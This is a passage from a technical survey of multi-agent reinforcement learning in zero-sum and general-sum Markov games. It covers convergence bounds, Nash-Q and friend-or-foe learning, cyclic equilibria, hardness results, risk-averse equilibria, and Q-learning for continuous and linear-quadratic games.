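| A³K(1−β/2)^((K−z−1)/2) / (τ³λ(1−γ)⁷) | Stopping each round after K moves | K ≥ 4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| A²z√α / (τ^(5/2)λ^(5/4)(1−γ)^(13/2)) | Noise in the fast weights | α ≤ 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| A³β / (τ³λ²(1−γ)⁷α) | Policies that move while the fast weights adapt | β/α ≤ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
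| A³z²α / (τ⁴λ^(5/2)(1−γ)⁷) | Noise in the fast weights | α ≤ 5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A⁵β² / (τ⁵λ⁴(1−γ)⁸α²) | Policies that move while the fast weights adapt | β/α ≤ 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The temperature term is 0.693τ/0.01, so a gap of 0.1 requires τ ≤ 0.00144. Then τ³ is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the fifth term is 8/(3 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁷) times β/α, so β/α can be at most 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. With the largest α that the fourth term allows, β is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸, and the run takes more than 10⁵³ moves.

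These figures are optimistic. For the total to be 0.1, all seven terms would have to be smaller still. The proof's constant on the temperature term is about 48, which lowers τ to 0.00003 and the ratio to about 3 × 10⁻²³. λ also can't exceed 1/d, where d is the number of features.

### Testing the assumptions

**Exploration under every policy.** The theorem requires λ > 0, where λ is the smallest average squared value estimate over all weight vectors of norm 1 and all pairs of softmax policies that the features allow. Each average covers the moves that the pair of policies produces. In a table, λ is the smallest probability of any state-action pair under these policies. Large enough weights can push a softmax probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the assumption as stated excludes every table in which a player has a choice.

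The paper points out that the projection keeps the weights bounded, so every action has some minimum probability. But that minimum is tiny when the temperature τ is low. In a table with one state and two actions, weights inside a ball of radius M can reduce an action's probability to 1/(1 + exp(√2M/τ)). The theorem also requires M to be at least 1/(√λ(1 − γ)), so that the ball contains the correct weights, and τ to be at most 1/(1 − γ). These requirements conflict, because M√λ never exceeds 0.53τ and is therefore at most 0.53/(1 − γ), which is less than the required 1/(1 − γ).

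A radius of about 14 would probably resolve this conflict, because it would contain the correct weights when γ = 0.9. But with that radius and a temperature of τ = 0.00144, λ would be about 10⁻⁶⁰²⁰. The theorem's sample count is polynomial in 1/λ, so it becomes very large if λ shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls. With fewer features than entries, λ can stay above zero at any temperature if every greedy policy visits enough different feature vectors.

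The theorem assumes zero Bellman error, meaning that each player's features can exactly represent the result of a Bellman step on own-action values for every softmax policy the opponent can represent. A table always meets this condition, but linear features may not, even in very simple games.

Suppose two players play matching pennies at 100 positions x = 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1, and the next position is random whatever they do. Player 2 has a single feature, equal to x for heads and −x for tails, with weight θ. At position x, player 1's expected immediate payoff from heads is then tanh(θx/τ). Across the 100 positions, these payoffs form a vector, and the vectors for different θ span all 100 dimensions. Player 1 therefore needs at least 100 features to represent its payoffs exactly for every θ, even though player 2 has only one feature. A joint Q-function avoids this problem because its Bellman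 step does not depend on the opponent's policy, and four joint features plus a constant would represent this game exactly.

The required projection radius M is unknown because it depends on λ, which depends on the transition probabilities that the players are trying to learn about. The paper leaves removing the projection to future work, along with improving the rate, which it conjectures is not tight.

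### What a practitioner can take from the bound

The theorem does not provide usable settings. In double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻³¹ would stop changing a weight before the weight reached 10⁻¹³. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence about how the algorithm behaves at practical settings.

The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show that larger steps fail either. In matching pennies with exact averages, the slow update follows the same rule as the softmax learners in the previous section. Their stability condition at τ = 0.00144 allows β up to about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is more than 40 orders of magnitude above the β in the table.

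The design is easier to use than the numbers in the bound. It suggests choosing actions with a slow copy of an independent Q-network and using the same ratio of learning rates for both players. The bound also suggests tuning the temperature first, then the speed of the slow copy, and last the number of moves between target updates. The theorem covers only linear features, so experiments are needed to show whether this helps a neural network.

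### The tabular versions

The exponential dependence on temperature is explicit in the tabular predecessor, *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, which updates the policy tables directly toward smoothed best responses. For a matrix game with a fixed temperature, they prove that the number of samples needed grows only as 1/ε, where ε is the regularized Nash gap. But with payoffs between −1 and 1, softmax can make one action exp(2/τ) times as likely as another. The estimate for the rare action then improves very slowly, and the policies must change more slowly still. With two actions and τ = 0.1, their condition limits β/α to about 3 × 10⁻²⁹.

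Sayin and colleagues' decentralized Q-learning has only an asymptotic guarantee. Its players learn action values quickly and state values slowly, again from their own rewards. If the temperature settles at τ, the bound in *Supplementary Materials for “Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games”* limits the final error in the state values to about 2,900τ for γ = 0.9 and two actions per player. The error vanishes if the temperature falls to zero slowly enough. Under the supplement's example schedule, cooling from 1 to 0.1 with rewards of up to 1 would take more than 10¹⁵⁰ visits to each state.

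*Last-Iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that adjusts the action probabilities in each state by gradient steps and changes the state values slowly, so that each matrix game stays nearly fixed. It has a finite-time last-iterate convergence rate, but it too applies only to tables. When players must estimate values from play, it also needs an extra assumption that avoids the problem of exploration.

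All of these independent methods rely on the zero-sum structure. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that, under a standard type of complexity assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm lets independent learners reach accurate coarse correlated equilibria in every discounted general-sum game. The paper also gives an algorithm that reaches them in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

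## General-sum games, where each player has its own value function

Two players in a zero-sum game can share one joint Q-function, but in a general-sum game each player has its own, Q1(s,a,b) and Q2(s,a,b). Player 1 has to learn both, because Q2 influences what player 2 will do in the next state.

### Nash Q-learning

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace the matrix-game value in the target with the payoff at a Nash equilibrium. After the players choose a and b, receive r1 and r2 and arrive in s', each player makes two updates:

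Q1(s,a,b) ← (1 − α) Q1(s,a,b) + α [ r1 + γ Nash1(Q1(s'), Q2(s')) ]

Q2(s,a,b) ← (1 − α) Q2(s,a,b) + α [ r2 + γ Nash2(Q1(s'), Q2(s')) ]

Nash1 and Nash2 are the two players' expected payoffs at an equilibrium of the matrix game with payoffs Q1(s') and Q2(s'). In a zero-sum game, learning with these values is minimax-Q. In other games, player 1 has to observe player 2's rewards as well as its actions, and a rival may not reveal its rewards.

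Hu and Wellman prove convergence only under restrictions on the stage games, the matrix games that the current Q-values define in each state. Either every stage game that comes up during learning must have an outcome that gives each player its highest payoff in the matrix, or every one must have a saddle point, here meaning an equilibrium at which neither player loses if the other deviates. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) object in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the restrictions apply to all the intermediate Q-values, so a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy them, and it is hard to check in advance whether it does.

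The restrictions are not always necessary for convergence. Hu and Wellman tested the method on two grid games whose stage games violated the restrictions. Learning always converged in the game with one equilibrium Q-function but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three.

### Friend-or-foe Q-learning

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, turned the two restrictions into two algorithms. They differ in the value that player 1 gives to the next state:

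Friend: V1(s') = max over a and b of Q1(s',a,b)

Foe: V1(s') = val Q1(s')

If some outcome is best for both players, player 1's payoff there is the largest entry of Q1, which is the friend value. At a saddle point, player 1's strategy guarantees its equilibrium payoff, because player 2 can't lower it by deviating. Player 2's strategy also prevents player 1 from getting more, so the payoff is the matrix-game value of Q1.

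In both cases the value depends only on Q1, and it changes by no more than the largest change in any entry of Q1. The contraction proof for zero-sum games therefore applies, and player 1 doesn't need to know player 2's rewards.

The contraction holds in every game, so both algorithms always have a limit. The restrictions ensure that this limit is an equilibrium. Suppose two people want to go out together, but player 1 prefers the café and player 2 the cinema (player 1's payoff comes first):

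| | Player 2 goes to the café | Player 2 goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 goes to the café | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 goes to the cinema | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two friend learners each go to their own favorite place expecting a payoff of 2, so they end up in different places and get 0. Two foe learners each secure an expected payoff of 2/3 by going to their own favorite place a third of the time. These strategies are not an equilibrium, because player 1 could earn 4/3 by always going to the café.

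### How a small error switches the equilibrium

The tabular proof does not guarantee that Nash-Q converges in this game, because its second premise fails. Both players going to the café is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the cinema. Suppose the solver picks the equilibrium with the larger total payoff and chooses the café in a tie. Both totals are 3, so it chooses the café and player 1's value is 2. If the estimate of player 2's payoff at the cinema is 0.01 too high, the cinema total becomes 3.01, the solver switches to the cinema, and player 1's value drops to 1.

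An error of 0.01 has changed the value by 1, so with γ = 0.9 the Bellman step multiplies the difference between two tables by 90 instead of shrinking it. This happens even though every entry has its own parameter, and neural networks seldom have errors as small as 0.01. Jeong and Lee (2026) note that convergence guarantees for Nash-based learning typically hold only in restricted settings or for weaker equilibrium concepts, because the Nash operator is not a contraction in general.

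If each player keeps its own estimates, their solvers may also choose different equilibria. Player 1 might then go to the café while player 2 goes to the cinema, and both get 0. Players can't miscoordinate in this way in zero-sum games, because any optimal strategy for player 1 forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for player 2.

Players' values can change continuously even when their strategies jump. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, use a game in which both players get 1 if they both choose the first action, c if they both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. As c rises past 1, the usual selection rules switch from the first action to the second. But each player's value is the larger of 1 and c, which changes without a jump, so the friend update still contracts. The remaining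 risk is that the players' estimates disagree about which action is better.

Independent learners can also reach an equilibrium when their interests are identical. Donmez and colleagues prove this for their actor-dual-critic method, with an error proportional to the exploration rate. Identical-interest games can have several equilibria with different values, so the learners may not reach the best one.

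### When correct Q-values are not enough

Even perfect Q-values may not determine how to play. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman demonstrate this with a two-state game in which only one player at a time has a choice and the discount factor is 0.75.

| State and action | Next state | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 1 | 0 |
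| State 1, player 1 sends | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so player 2 prefers to keep, and player 1 prefers to send again. Therefore, no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12, although neither player has to hide a move from the other.

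At this equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1 in state 1 and to player 2 in state 2. The Q-values show that each player is indifferent, but they don't contain the probabilities 2/3 and 5/12.

If player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and its reward when player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25, all eight equilibrium Q-values stay the same, but player 2 now has to send with probability 1/2. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game in this class has a counterpart with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium. They suggest that storing state values as well might solve the problem. It would in this example, because player 1's value of state 2 is 16/3 in the original game and 5 in the modified one.

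Value iteration doesn't find the stationary equilibrium either. Starting from values of 0, it soon cycles through five pairs of policies. Player 1's value of state 1 keeps moving between about 5.2 and 6.8, but at the stationary equilibrium it is 4. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that this failure occurs under any rule for selecting equilibria.

The cycle is an equilibrium if the players follow it in reverse. In each round of five steps, both players keep for the first two, then only player 2 sends, then both send, and then only player 1 sends. Each choice is best given the steps that follow, but the players need a shared clock to know where they are in the cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium.

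They also ran value iteration, with known game rules and no sampling, on thousands of random games. When players took turns, it reached a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the games. When players moved simultaneously and had three actions each, none of eight selection rules led to a stationary equilibrium in up to 26% of the games. Value iteration with the rule that maximizes total payoff still reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time.

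### What is hard to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum matrix game is believed to be hard for every algorithm, not only for methods that cycle. The problem is among the hardest in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a general polynomial-time algorithm. A coarse correlated equilibrium, however, can be found efficiently with a linear program.

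This advantage disappears in Markov games if the policies must be stationary. Daskalakis et al. (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, prove that approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is intractable, even with two players who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy. Every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, so finding one is at least as hard.

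Independent learning is also limited by computation, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret to all the players in every general-sum game of finite length. If every player has low regret against all the policies it could have used, then picking one of the past training games at random and playing its policies is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster, Golowich and Kakade proved in 2023 that even a central program that knows the rules can't, in every such game, efficiently find a short list of policy pairs that gives such an equilibrium when one pair is picked at random.

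Yorulmaz and colleagues extended this result to discounted games. They convert an n by n matrix game into a Markov game in which about log n moves matter, so that any short enough list of policies yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. Under their complexity assumption, finding that equilibrium takes roughly n^(log n) steps. The result applies when the required accuracy becomes stricter as the game grows, so it does not rule out efficient learning to a fixed accuracy.

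### What escapes the hardness results

Coarse correlated equilibria can be computed efficiently if the policies may change from move to move. In a game with known rules and a fixed number of moves, a program can start at the last move and work backward, solving a linear program in each state. This doesn't require a fixed point, so it works even though the operator is not a contraction. A discounted game can be approximated the same way by cutting it off after enough moves, because later rewards count for little. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, all rewards after the first 51 moves are worth less than 0.05 in total.

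Players can also learn such equilibria from play. Yorulmaz and colleagues describe SPoCMAR, a decentralized algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples and polynomial computing time. However, the players must share a source of randomness, both during learning and when they use the resulting policies.

Yorulmaz and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses no shared randomness. Each player adjusts its action probabilities using its own action values, with smaller learning rates for earlier moves. Changing an early move affects which later states come up, so the early policies have to change slowly while the later ones adapt.

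The guarantee is very weak at practical accuracies. For two players with two actions each, γ = 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound requires more than 10⁴⁰⁰ training games, even if each player learns its exact action values after every game. In experiments on four small games, including a chain of café-or-cinema choices, the players' possible gains shrank within 1,000 training games when players learned exact values, and over 500,000 when they learned only from their own moves and costs.

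### Nash-Q with linear features

Working backward also makes Nash-Q possible with linear features. In 2023, Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo proposed such an algorithm, which Gonzales and colleagues call NQ-OVI. Like Xie and colleagues' zero-sum algorithm, it adds exploration bonuses, but it computes a Nash equilibrium of each estimated stage game instead of a coarse correlated equilibrium. Its regret bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

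The regret bound assumes that a solver returns a Nash equilibrium of every stage game, which is hard to compute. Gonzales and colleagues add that small errors in the weights can make the solver return a different equilibrium from one training game to the next. The bound does not prevent these switches because it only limits what players could gain by deviating.

### Making the equilibrium unique

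Another way to avoid this problem is to use a different kind of equilibrium, one that changes smoothly with the payoffs. Softmax play has such an equilibrium when it is random enough. At temperatures τ above 0.75, the café game has only one smoothed equilibrium. At τ = 1, each player goes to its favorite place about 57% of the time, and the error of 0.01 that lowered player 1's value by 1 now lowers its expected payoff by only about 0.002. However, each player earns only about 0.73, while even the less favored player would earn 1 if both went to the same place.

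The temperature needed depends on the payoffs. If they were ten times as large, it would have to exceed 7.5. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, remove this dependence by making the players risk-averse as well. If player 2's strategy is y, player 1 chooses the x that maximizes

min_p [ Σ_a Σ_b x(a) p(b) Q1(s,a,b) + D(p,y) ] − ε ν(x)

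Here p is an imagined strategy for player 2. Player 1 prepares for the worst p, but the penalty D(p,y) makes strategies far from y matter less. The last term penalizes strategies that are close to deterministic, with strength ε. Player 2 solves the same kind of problem with Q2, and a pair of strategies that solves both is a risk-averse quantal-response equilibrium.

Each player is in effect playing a zero-sum game against its imagined opponent, and the real opponent affects that game only through D. The payoffs cancel in the condition for uniqueness, so a suitable choice of D, ε and ν gives a single equilibrium whatever the payoffs are. The equilibrium strategies then change at most in proportion to changes in the Q-values.

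Zhang and Mazumdar then use this equilibrium's value in the Bellman operator and prove that it contracts if

γ < α / ( α + 2L (√|A| + √|B|) )

where α measures how strongly the penalties curve, L is the fastest rate at which D changes with the opponent's strategy, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions. Repeated Bellman steps then converge to the equilibrium. (The theorem also requires D to satisfy the triangle inequality, which a penalty with this curvature can't do, but the proof works without it.)

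The condition on γ is restrictive. If D is zero when the imagined and real opponents agree, the required curvature means L must be at least α/√2. With two actions per player, γ must then be below 0.2, so a reward two moves ahead counts for less than 4% of an immediate one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the operator may also contract at larger discount factors. Zhang and Mazumdar's update uses the exact operator, which requires the transition probabilities. They report no experiments.

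### Risk-averse learning in practice

Gonzales and colleagues avoid the limit on γ by studying games with a fixed number of moves. Their algorithm, RQRE-OVI, follows the same steps as NQ-OVI but computes a risk-averse equilibrium in each state. For linear Markov games, they prove that regret grows with the square root of the number of training games, apart from terms due to errors in estimating risk and solving the stage games. They measure this regret in risk-adjusted payoffs, so low regret does not mean the policies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

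They compared three algorithms: RQRE-OVI, NQ-OVI and a version with randomness but no risk aversion. One test was a stag hunt on a 9 by 9 grid. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each and two who both hunt hare get 2 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 2. The most risk-averse learners settled on hare, with team returns near 20, and the least risk-averse settled on stag, with returns near 60. (The paper defines a larger τ as more risk-averse, but its experiments treat a smaller τ that way.)

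Gonzales and colleagues then replaced some of the partner's moves with a fixed action. The hare hunters kept most of their return, while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. These results are measured as shares of each learner's original return, which makes players who started low look better. For example, a team that keeps 40% of a return of 60 earns 24, more than a team that keeps all of a return of 20.

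The evidence is stronger in Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. When players were paired with the partners they had trained with, RQRE-OVI's return was at least as high as NQ-OVI's. When 30% of the partner's moves were replaced, moderately risk-averse RQRE-OVI learners kept 60% to 80% of their return, while NQ-OVI and RQRE-OVI without risk aversion both kept less than 40%. This suggests that risk aversion, not just randomness, makes the policies robust.

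In a further test, RQRE-OVI agents cooked with NQ-OVI agents they had not trained with. The moderately risk-averse RQRE-OVI agents earned two to three times as much reward as their partners, but this comparison does not show whether the pair delivered more soup.

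## Continuous actions when the best reply can be computed

The fifth premise of the tabular proof is that the learner can solve the matrix game in each state. If each player picks a number from a range, such as a steering angle, the joint Q-values form a surface over pairs (a,b) instead of a matrix. The linear program for the game's value then has infinitely many unknowns, because player 1's mixed strategy is a distribution over a range. It also has one inequality for every possible b. A learner can avoid this program by restricting the actions to a grid or by limiting the surface to shapes whose saddle point has a formula.

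### A surface with no pure saddle point

Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game with a continuous payoff on closed, bounded ranges always has a value in mixed strategies. Such a game may not have a pure saddle point. For example, suppose player 1 picks a and player 2 picks b, both between 0 and 1, and player 1 receives (a − b)². Player 1 wants the numbers to be far apart, and player 2 wants them to match.

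If player 1 commits first, player 2 copies player 1's action and the payoff is 0. If player 2 commits first, player 1 goes to whichever end of the interval is farther away, so player 2 does best with b = 1/2, which gives a payoff of 1/4. The max-min is 0 and the min-max is 1/4, so no pair of pure actions is a saddle point.

When the players move together, player 1 can choose 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin. This earns ½b² + ½(1 − b)² = 1/4 + (b − 1/2)² on average, which is at least 1/4. Player 2 can hold the payoff to 1/4 by always choosing 1/2, so the mixed value is 1/4 and only player 1 has to randomize.

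This happens because the surface bends upward in both a and b. The upward bend in b gives player 2 a single best reply in the interior, and the upward bend in a puts player 1's best replies at the ends of the range. A surface that bends downward in a and upward in b always has a pure saddle point.

### The Isaacs condition

The order of moves matters less if the players can keep adjusting their actions. In a differential game, the state changes continuously over time. Plaksin and Kalev (2024), in *Zero-Sum Positional Differential Games as a Framework for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider games of this kind in which one player chooses u to minimize a cost and the other chooses v to maximize it. The state x moves at speed f(x,u,v), and cost builds up at the rate c(x,u,v). The Isaacs condition is

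min_u max_v [ s·f(x,u,v) + c(x,u,v) ] = max_v min_u [ s·f(x,u,v) + c(x,u,v) ]

for every state x and every vector s. The vector s stands for the slope of the value, meaning how fast the future cost rises as the state shifts. Over a short time Δt, the players' actions change the total cost by about Δt times the bracket. Under the condition, a player who sees the other's action first gains nothing at this order, and the advantage of moving second vanishes as Δt shrinks.

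The condition holds whenever u and v contribute separate terms to f and to c, for example when a motor and a gust of wind both push on the same object. It fails if the state moves at speed cos(u + v) and the players compete over its final position, because whoever moves second can set the cosine to 1 or −1. Starting from 0, the state reaches 1 after one unit of time if the minimizer has to move first and −1 if the maximizer does, however short the steps are.

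Even under the Isaacs condition, the game may lack a pure equilibrium in discrete time. Suppose x changes at rate u + v, each player can choose only −1 or 1, and the final cost is x². If x = 0 before the last step and the minimizer moves first, the maximizer copies the move and the cost is 4Δt². If the maximizer moves first, the minimizer cancels the move and the cost is 0. The difference is 0.04 with ten steps per unit of time and 0.0004 with a hundred.

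Plaksin and Kalev use this to justify a single network for both players. If the Isaacs condition holds, the value of the game varies smoothly, and the steps are short enough, one joint Q-function approximately satisfies both the min-max and the max-min Bellman equations. Each player can use it to choose a pure action and come close to the value of the game. If the players' actions u and v also contribute separate terms, the Q-function splits into Q1(x,u) + Q2(x,v).

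When the game has no saddle point, a learner can keep two value functions, one for each order of moves. *Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2018) computes these upper and lower values separately and proves that they differ.

### Grids, and how fast they grow

A grid turns the surface back into a matrix, so minimax-Q applies unchanged, but it introduces a discretization error. In the (a − b)² game, evenly spaced grids that contain 1/2 give the correct value of 1/4. The value is 1/2 with only the points 0 and 1, about 0.278 with four points, and about 0.253 with ten.

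A finer grid gets expensive when actions have several dimensions. With k positions in each of d dimensions per player, the matrix has k^(2d) entries. Robot joints are a typical case, with one dimension per joint. The table uses nine positions per dimension:

| Dimensions per player | Entries in the joint matrix | Outputs if every dimension has its own values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 18 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 36 |
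| 3 | 531,441 | 54 |
| 6 | about 280 billion | 108 |

The last column comes from factored or decoupled Q-learning, which gives each dimension its own short list of values and adds or averages them. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) notes that choosing the best position in each dimension separately is exact only if the dimensions are independent. Suppose a player has two joints and earns 1 if they move the same way and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting sum of separate values is 1/2 for every combination, so the learner can't tell good moves from bad ones.

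*Learning from Suboptimal Data in Continuous Control via Auto-Regressive Soft Q-Network* (2025) lets the values for later dimensions depend on the choices in earlier ones, which solves this example. Another approach, the coarse-to-fine network, picks one of five intervals, divides it into five, and repeats. Three levels give 125 positions from 15 values, but a wrong choice at the first level can't be corrected later.

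Factoring still works well for many single-player control problems. Nooranbakht and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated tasks with 2 to 12 action dimensions. The method starts with three of nine positions per dimension, adds positions next to promising ones and removes weak ones. It had the highest average return on four tasks, came within 1.1% of the best method on three more, and was 3.4% behind on the last.

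Starting with a coarse grid mattered, since some runs collapsed when learners started with all nine positions. The adaptive rule was not the reason for the method's lead, because growth eventually activated every candidate position and removing the pruning changed returns by at most 1.1%. The method also made eight times as many updates per step as two of its competitors, which may explain part of its lead.

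Factoring across opponents is riskier than factoring across one player's own joints. If Q(s,a,b) = Q1(s,a) + Q2(s,b), each player's best action doesn't depend on the other's, so there is always a pure saddle point. For (a − b)² with evenly spread data, the best fit of this form is (a − 1/2)² + (b − 1/2)². This fit gives the correct value, 1/4, and the correct action for player 2, 1/2. But it makes always playing 0 or always playing 1 optimal for player 1, and an opponent who notices can match that action and hold player 1's payoff to 0.

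### Isaacs deep Q-networks

Plaksin and Kalev turned their theorem into two algorithms for actions on a grid. Isaacs DQN (IDQN) trains one joint network. Its targets use the average of the min-max and the max-min over the next state's matrix, so it never solves a linear program. The decomposed version (DIDQN) trains Q1(s,u) + Q2(s,v), for which the min-max and max-min are always equal. If the true surface has no saddle point, the averaged target is wrong. For (a − b)², the average would be 1/8 instead of the correct 1/4.

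The largest test used a simulated running robot in which one player controlled five joints and the opponent controlled a sixth. With three positions for each of the five joints (243 combinations) and 33 for the sixth, the joint network needs 243 × 33 = 8,019 outputs, while the decomposed one needs 243 + 33 = 276.

The study compared eight algorithms on eight games, training each five times for 50,000 steps. After training, it froze each player's policy, trained challengers against that policy with six different learning algorithms, and kept the challengers' best result, which is a stronger test than using a single exploiter.

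Three of the games have exact values known from theory, −0.5, 0 and 1. IDQN and DIDQN performed best in all eight games, and DIDQN was clearly better than IDQN on an inverted pendulum. In every game, separate joint networks for the two players did worse than a shared one. Plaksin and Kalev present the results as bar charts and do not give numbers for the gaps.

Nash-DQN and a pair of independent Q-networks were among the three worst methods. Plaksin and Kalev suspect that Nash-DQN did badly because its mixed strategies give good results only on average. But the training was also very short. At ten moves per game, 50,000 steps amount to 5,000 games, whereas Ding and colleagues trained Nash-DQN for 50,000 much longer games.

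The theorem does not strictly cover the experiments either. It requires the value to be smooth at every moment, including the end, but in the three games with known values, the final cost depends on the distance from zero or the largest coordinate, both of which have kinks. The good results therefore suggest that the method can work even when some of the theorem's assumptions are violated.

### A linear-quadratic game by hand

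For one family of games, the learner needs no grid, and the saddle point has an exact formula. The state is a number x, and the players' actions add to it:

x' = x + u + v

Each move adds x² + u² − g v² to an undiscounted total. The player choosing u minimizes this total and the player choosing v maximizes it. The minimizer tries to bring x to zero while keeping u small, and the maximizer tries to push x away from zero, though its own action subtracts g v² from the total.

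Suppose the value of a state is p x² for some number p. Then

Q(x,u,v) = x² + u² − g v² + p (x + u + v)²

At a saddle point, the slope of Q is zero in both u and v, which gives u = −p x' and v = p x'/g. Substituting these into x' = x + u + v gives x' = x / (1 + p(1 − 1/g)), and the value equation becomes

p = 1 + p / (1 + p(1 − 1/g))

This is a one-dimensional game Riccati equation, and its positive solution is p = ½ [1 + √(1 + 4g/(g − 1))]. With g = 5, p is about 1.725, compared with 1.618 when there is no adversary. The minimizer plays u = −0.725x, the maximizer plays v = 0.145x, and each step shrinks the state to 42% of its size.

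The solution is a saddle point only if Q bends downward in v. The coefficient of v² is p − g, so g must be larger than p:

| g | Solution p | g − p |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1.618 | – |
| 10 | 1.667 | 8.33 |
| 5 | 1.725 | 3.28 |
| 2.1 | 1.969 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.303 | −0.80 |

The saddle point disappears once g falls to 2. Below that, the maximizer can make the cost arbitrarily large, because a larger action always adds more to the cost than its penalty subtracts. The equation still has a positive solution at g = 1.5, so a program that solves it without checking the curvature would return a meaningless answer.

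Engineers study this game under the name H-infinity control, where v is a disturbance such as wind. For any g above 2, the minimizer's strategy guarantees that the total of x² + u² is at most p times the square of the starting state plus g times the total of v².

A formula can also exist when the state is discrete. One of Yorulmaz and colleagues' test games has two states, and its transition probabilities depend linearly on u and v. The future value therefore adds only linear terms to a quadratic cost, which leaves the curvature unchanged, and two linear equations give the saddle point in each state.

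### Learning the six weights

If the learner doesn't know the rules, it can estimate Q directly. Multiplying out the formula for Q with g = 5 gives

Q = 2.72x² + 2.72u² − 3.28v² + 3.45xu + 3.45xv + 3.45uv

Q is therefore exactly linear in six features, the products x², u², v², xu, xv and uv. If the learner starts from an estimate of this shape, with the right curvature in u and v, one Bellman step gives another function of the same shape. The best fit then loses nothing, and repeated fitting reproduces exact value iteration. This is a game that satisfies Bellman completeness without any assumption. (The guarantee is for full refitting. Small semi-gradient steps are a different update, and exact features alone do not make them stable.)

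Starting from p = 0, the successive estimates are 1, 1.556, 1.693 and 1.719. Near the solution, each round cuts the error to about 18% of its previous size. This contraction comes from the players' moves rather than from a discount factor. The moves shrink the state to 42% of its previous size, and therefore its square to 18%.

Al-Tamimi, Lewis and Abu-Khalaf developed a Q-learning method of this kind for linear games whose states and actions are vectors, in *Model-free Q-learning designs for linear discrete-time zero-sum games* (2007). The learner repeatedly fits the weights of the quadratic Q-function to observed moves and computes both players' strategies from the weights. Al-Tamimi and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the solution of the Riccati equation, and tested the method by designing an F-16 autopilot. Plaksin and Kalev credit them with showing that the two players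 in such games can share a Q-function, and regard this result as a special case of their own theorem.

The learner still needs varied data. If the players always choose u = −0.725x and v = 0.145x, all six features are multiples of x², and the learner can estimate one number instead of six. Both players have to add random variation to their actions, so the learner again depends on the opponent to explore.

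Policy iteration, which computes the exact cost of the current pair of strategies before improving them, can be faster than value iteration. Li, Xi and colleagues (2022) show in *Minimax Q-learning design for H∞ control of linear discrete-time systems* that such an algorithm is Newton's method for the Riccati equation, and they base a model-free minimax Q-learning method on it. In the scalar game, policy iteration starting from p = 1 gives 1.804, 1.7252 and then 1.72474, which is correct to five digits.

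A learner can instead estimate the rules of the game and solve the Riccati equation for the estimated model. Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos (2026), in *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, point out that the estimated game may have no saddle point even when the true one does. With g = 2.1, for example, the estimated game has no saddle point if the learner overestimates the effect of v on the state by 5%. Their algorithm moves each new estimate back toward the last safe model until a saddle point exists with some margin.

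They prove that regret, here the total cost minus the equilibrium cost, grows in proportion to the square root of the number of moves. The minimizer's mistakes raise the total cost and the maximizer's lower it, so they can partly cancel. The proof also shows that a small error in the model changes both strategies by a proportionate amount, whereas in matrix games it can make the optimal strategies jump.

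The linear-quadratic approach also works in continuous time. *Reinforcement Learning Method for Zero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games in Infinite Horizons* (Wang, 2026) proves that model-free learning converges in games with random disturbances if the data are varied enough. The guarantees are weaker for nonlinear systems. *A Q-Learning Algorithm to Solve the Two-Player Zero-Sum Game Problem* (Islam, Chen and Herrmann) trains a single network whose solution is valid only in a limited region of states, and proves only that its error stays bounded, not that it falls to zero.

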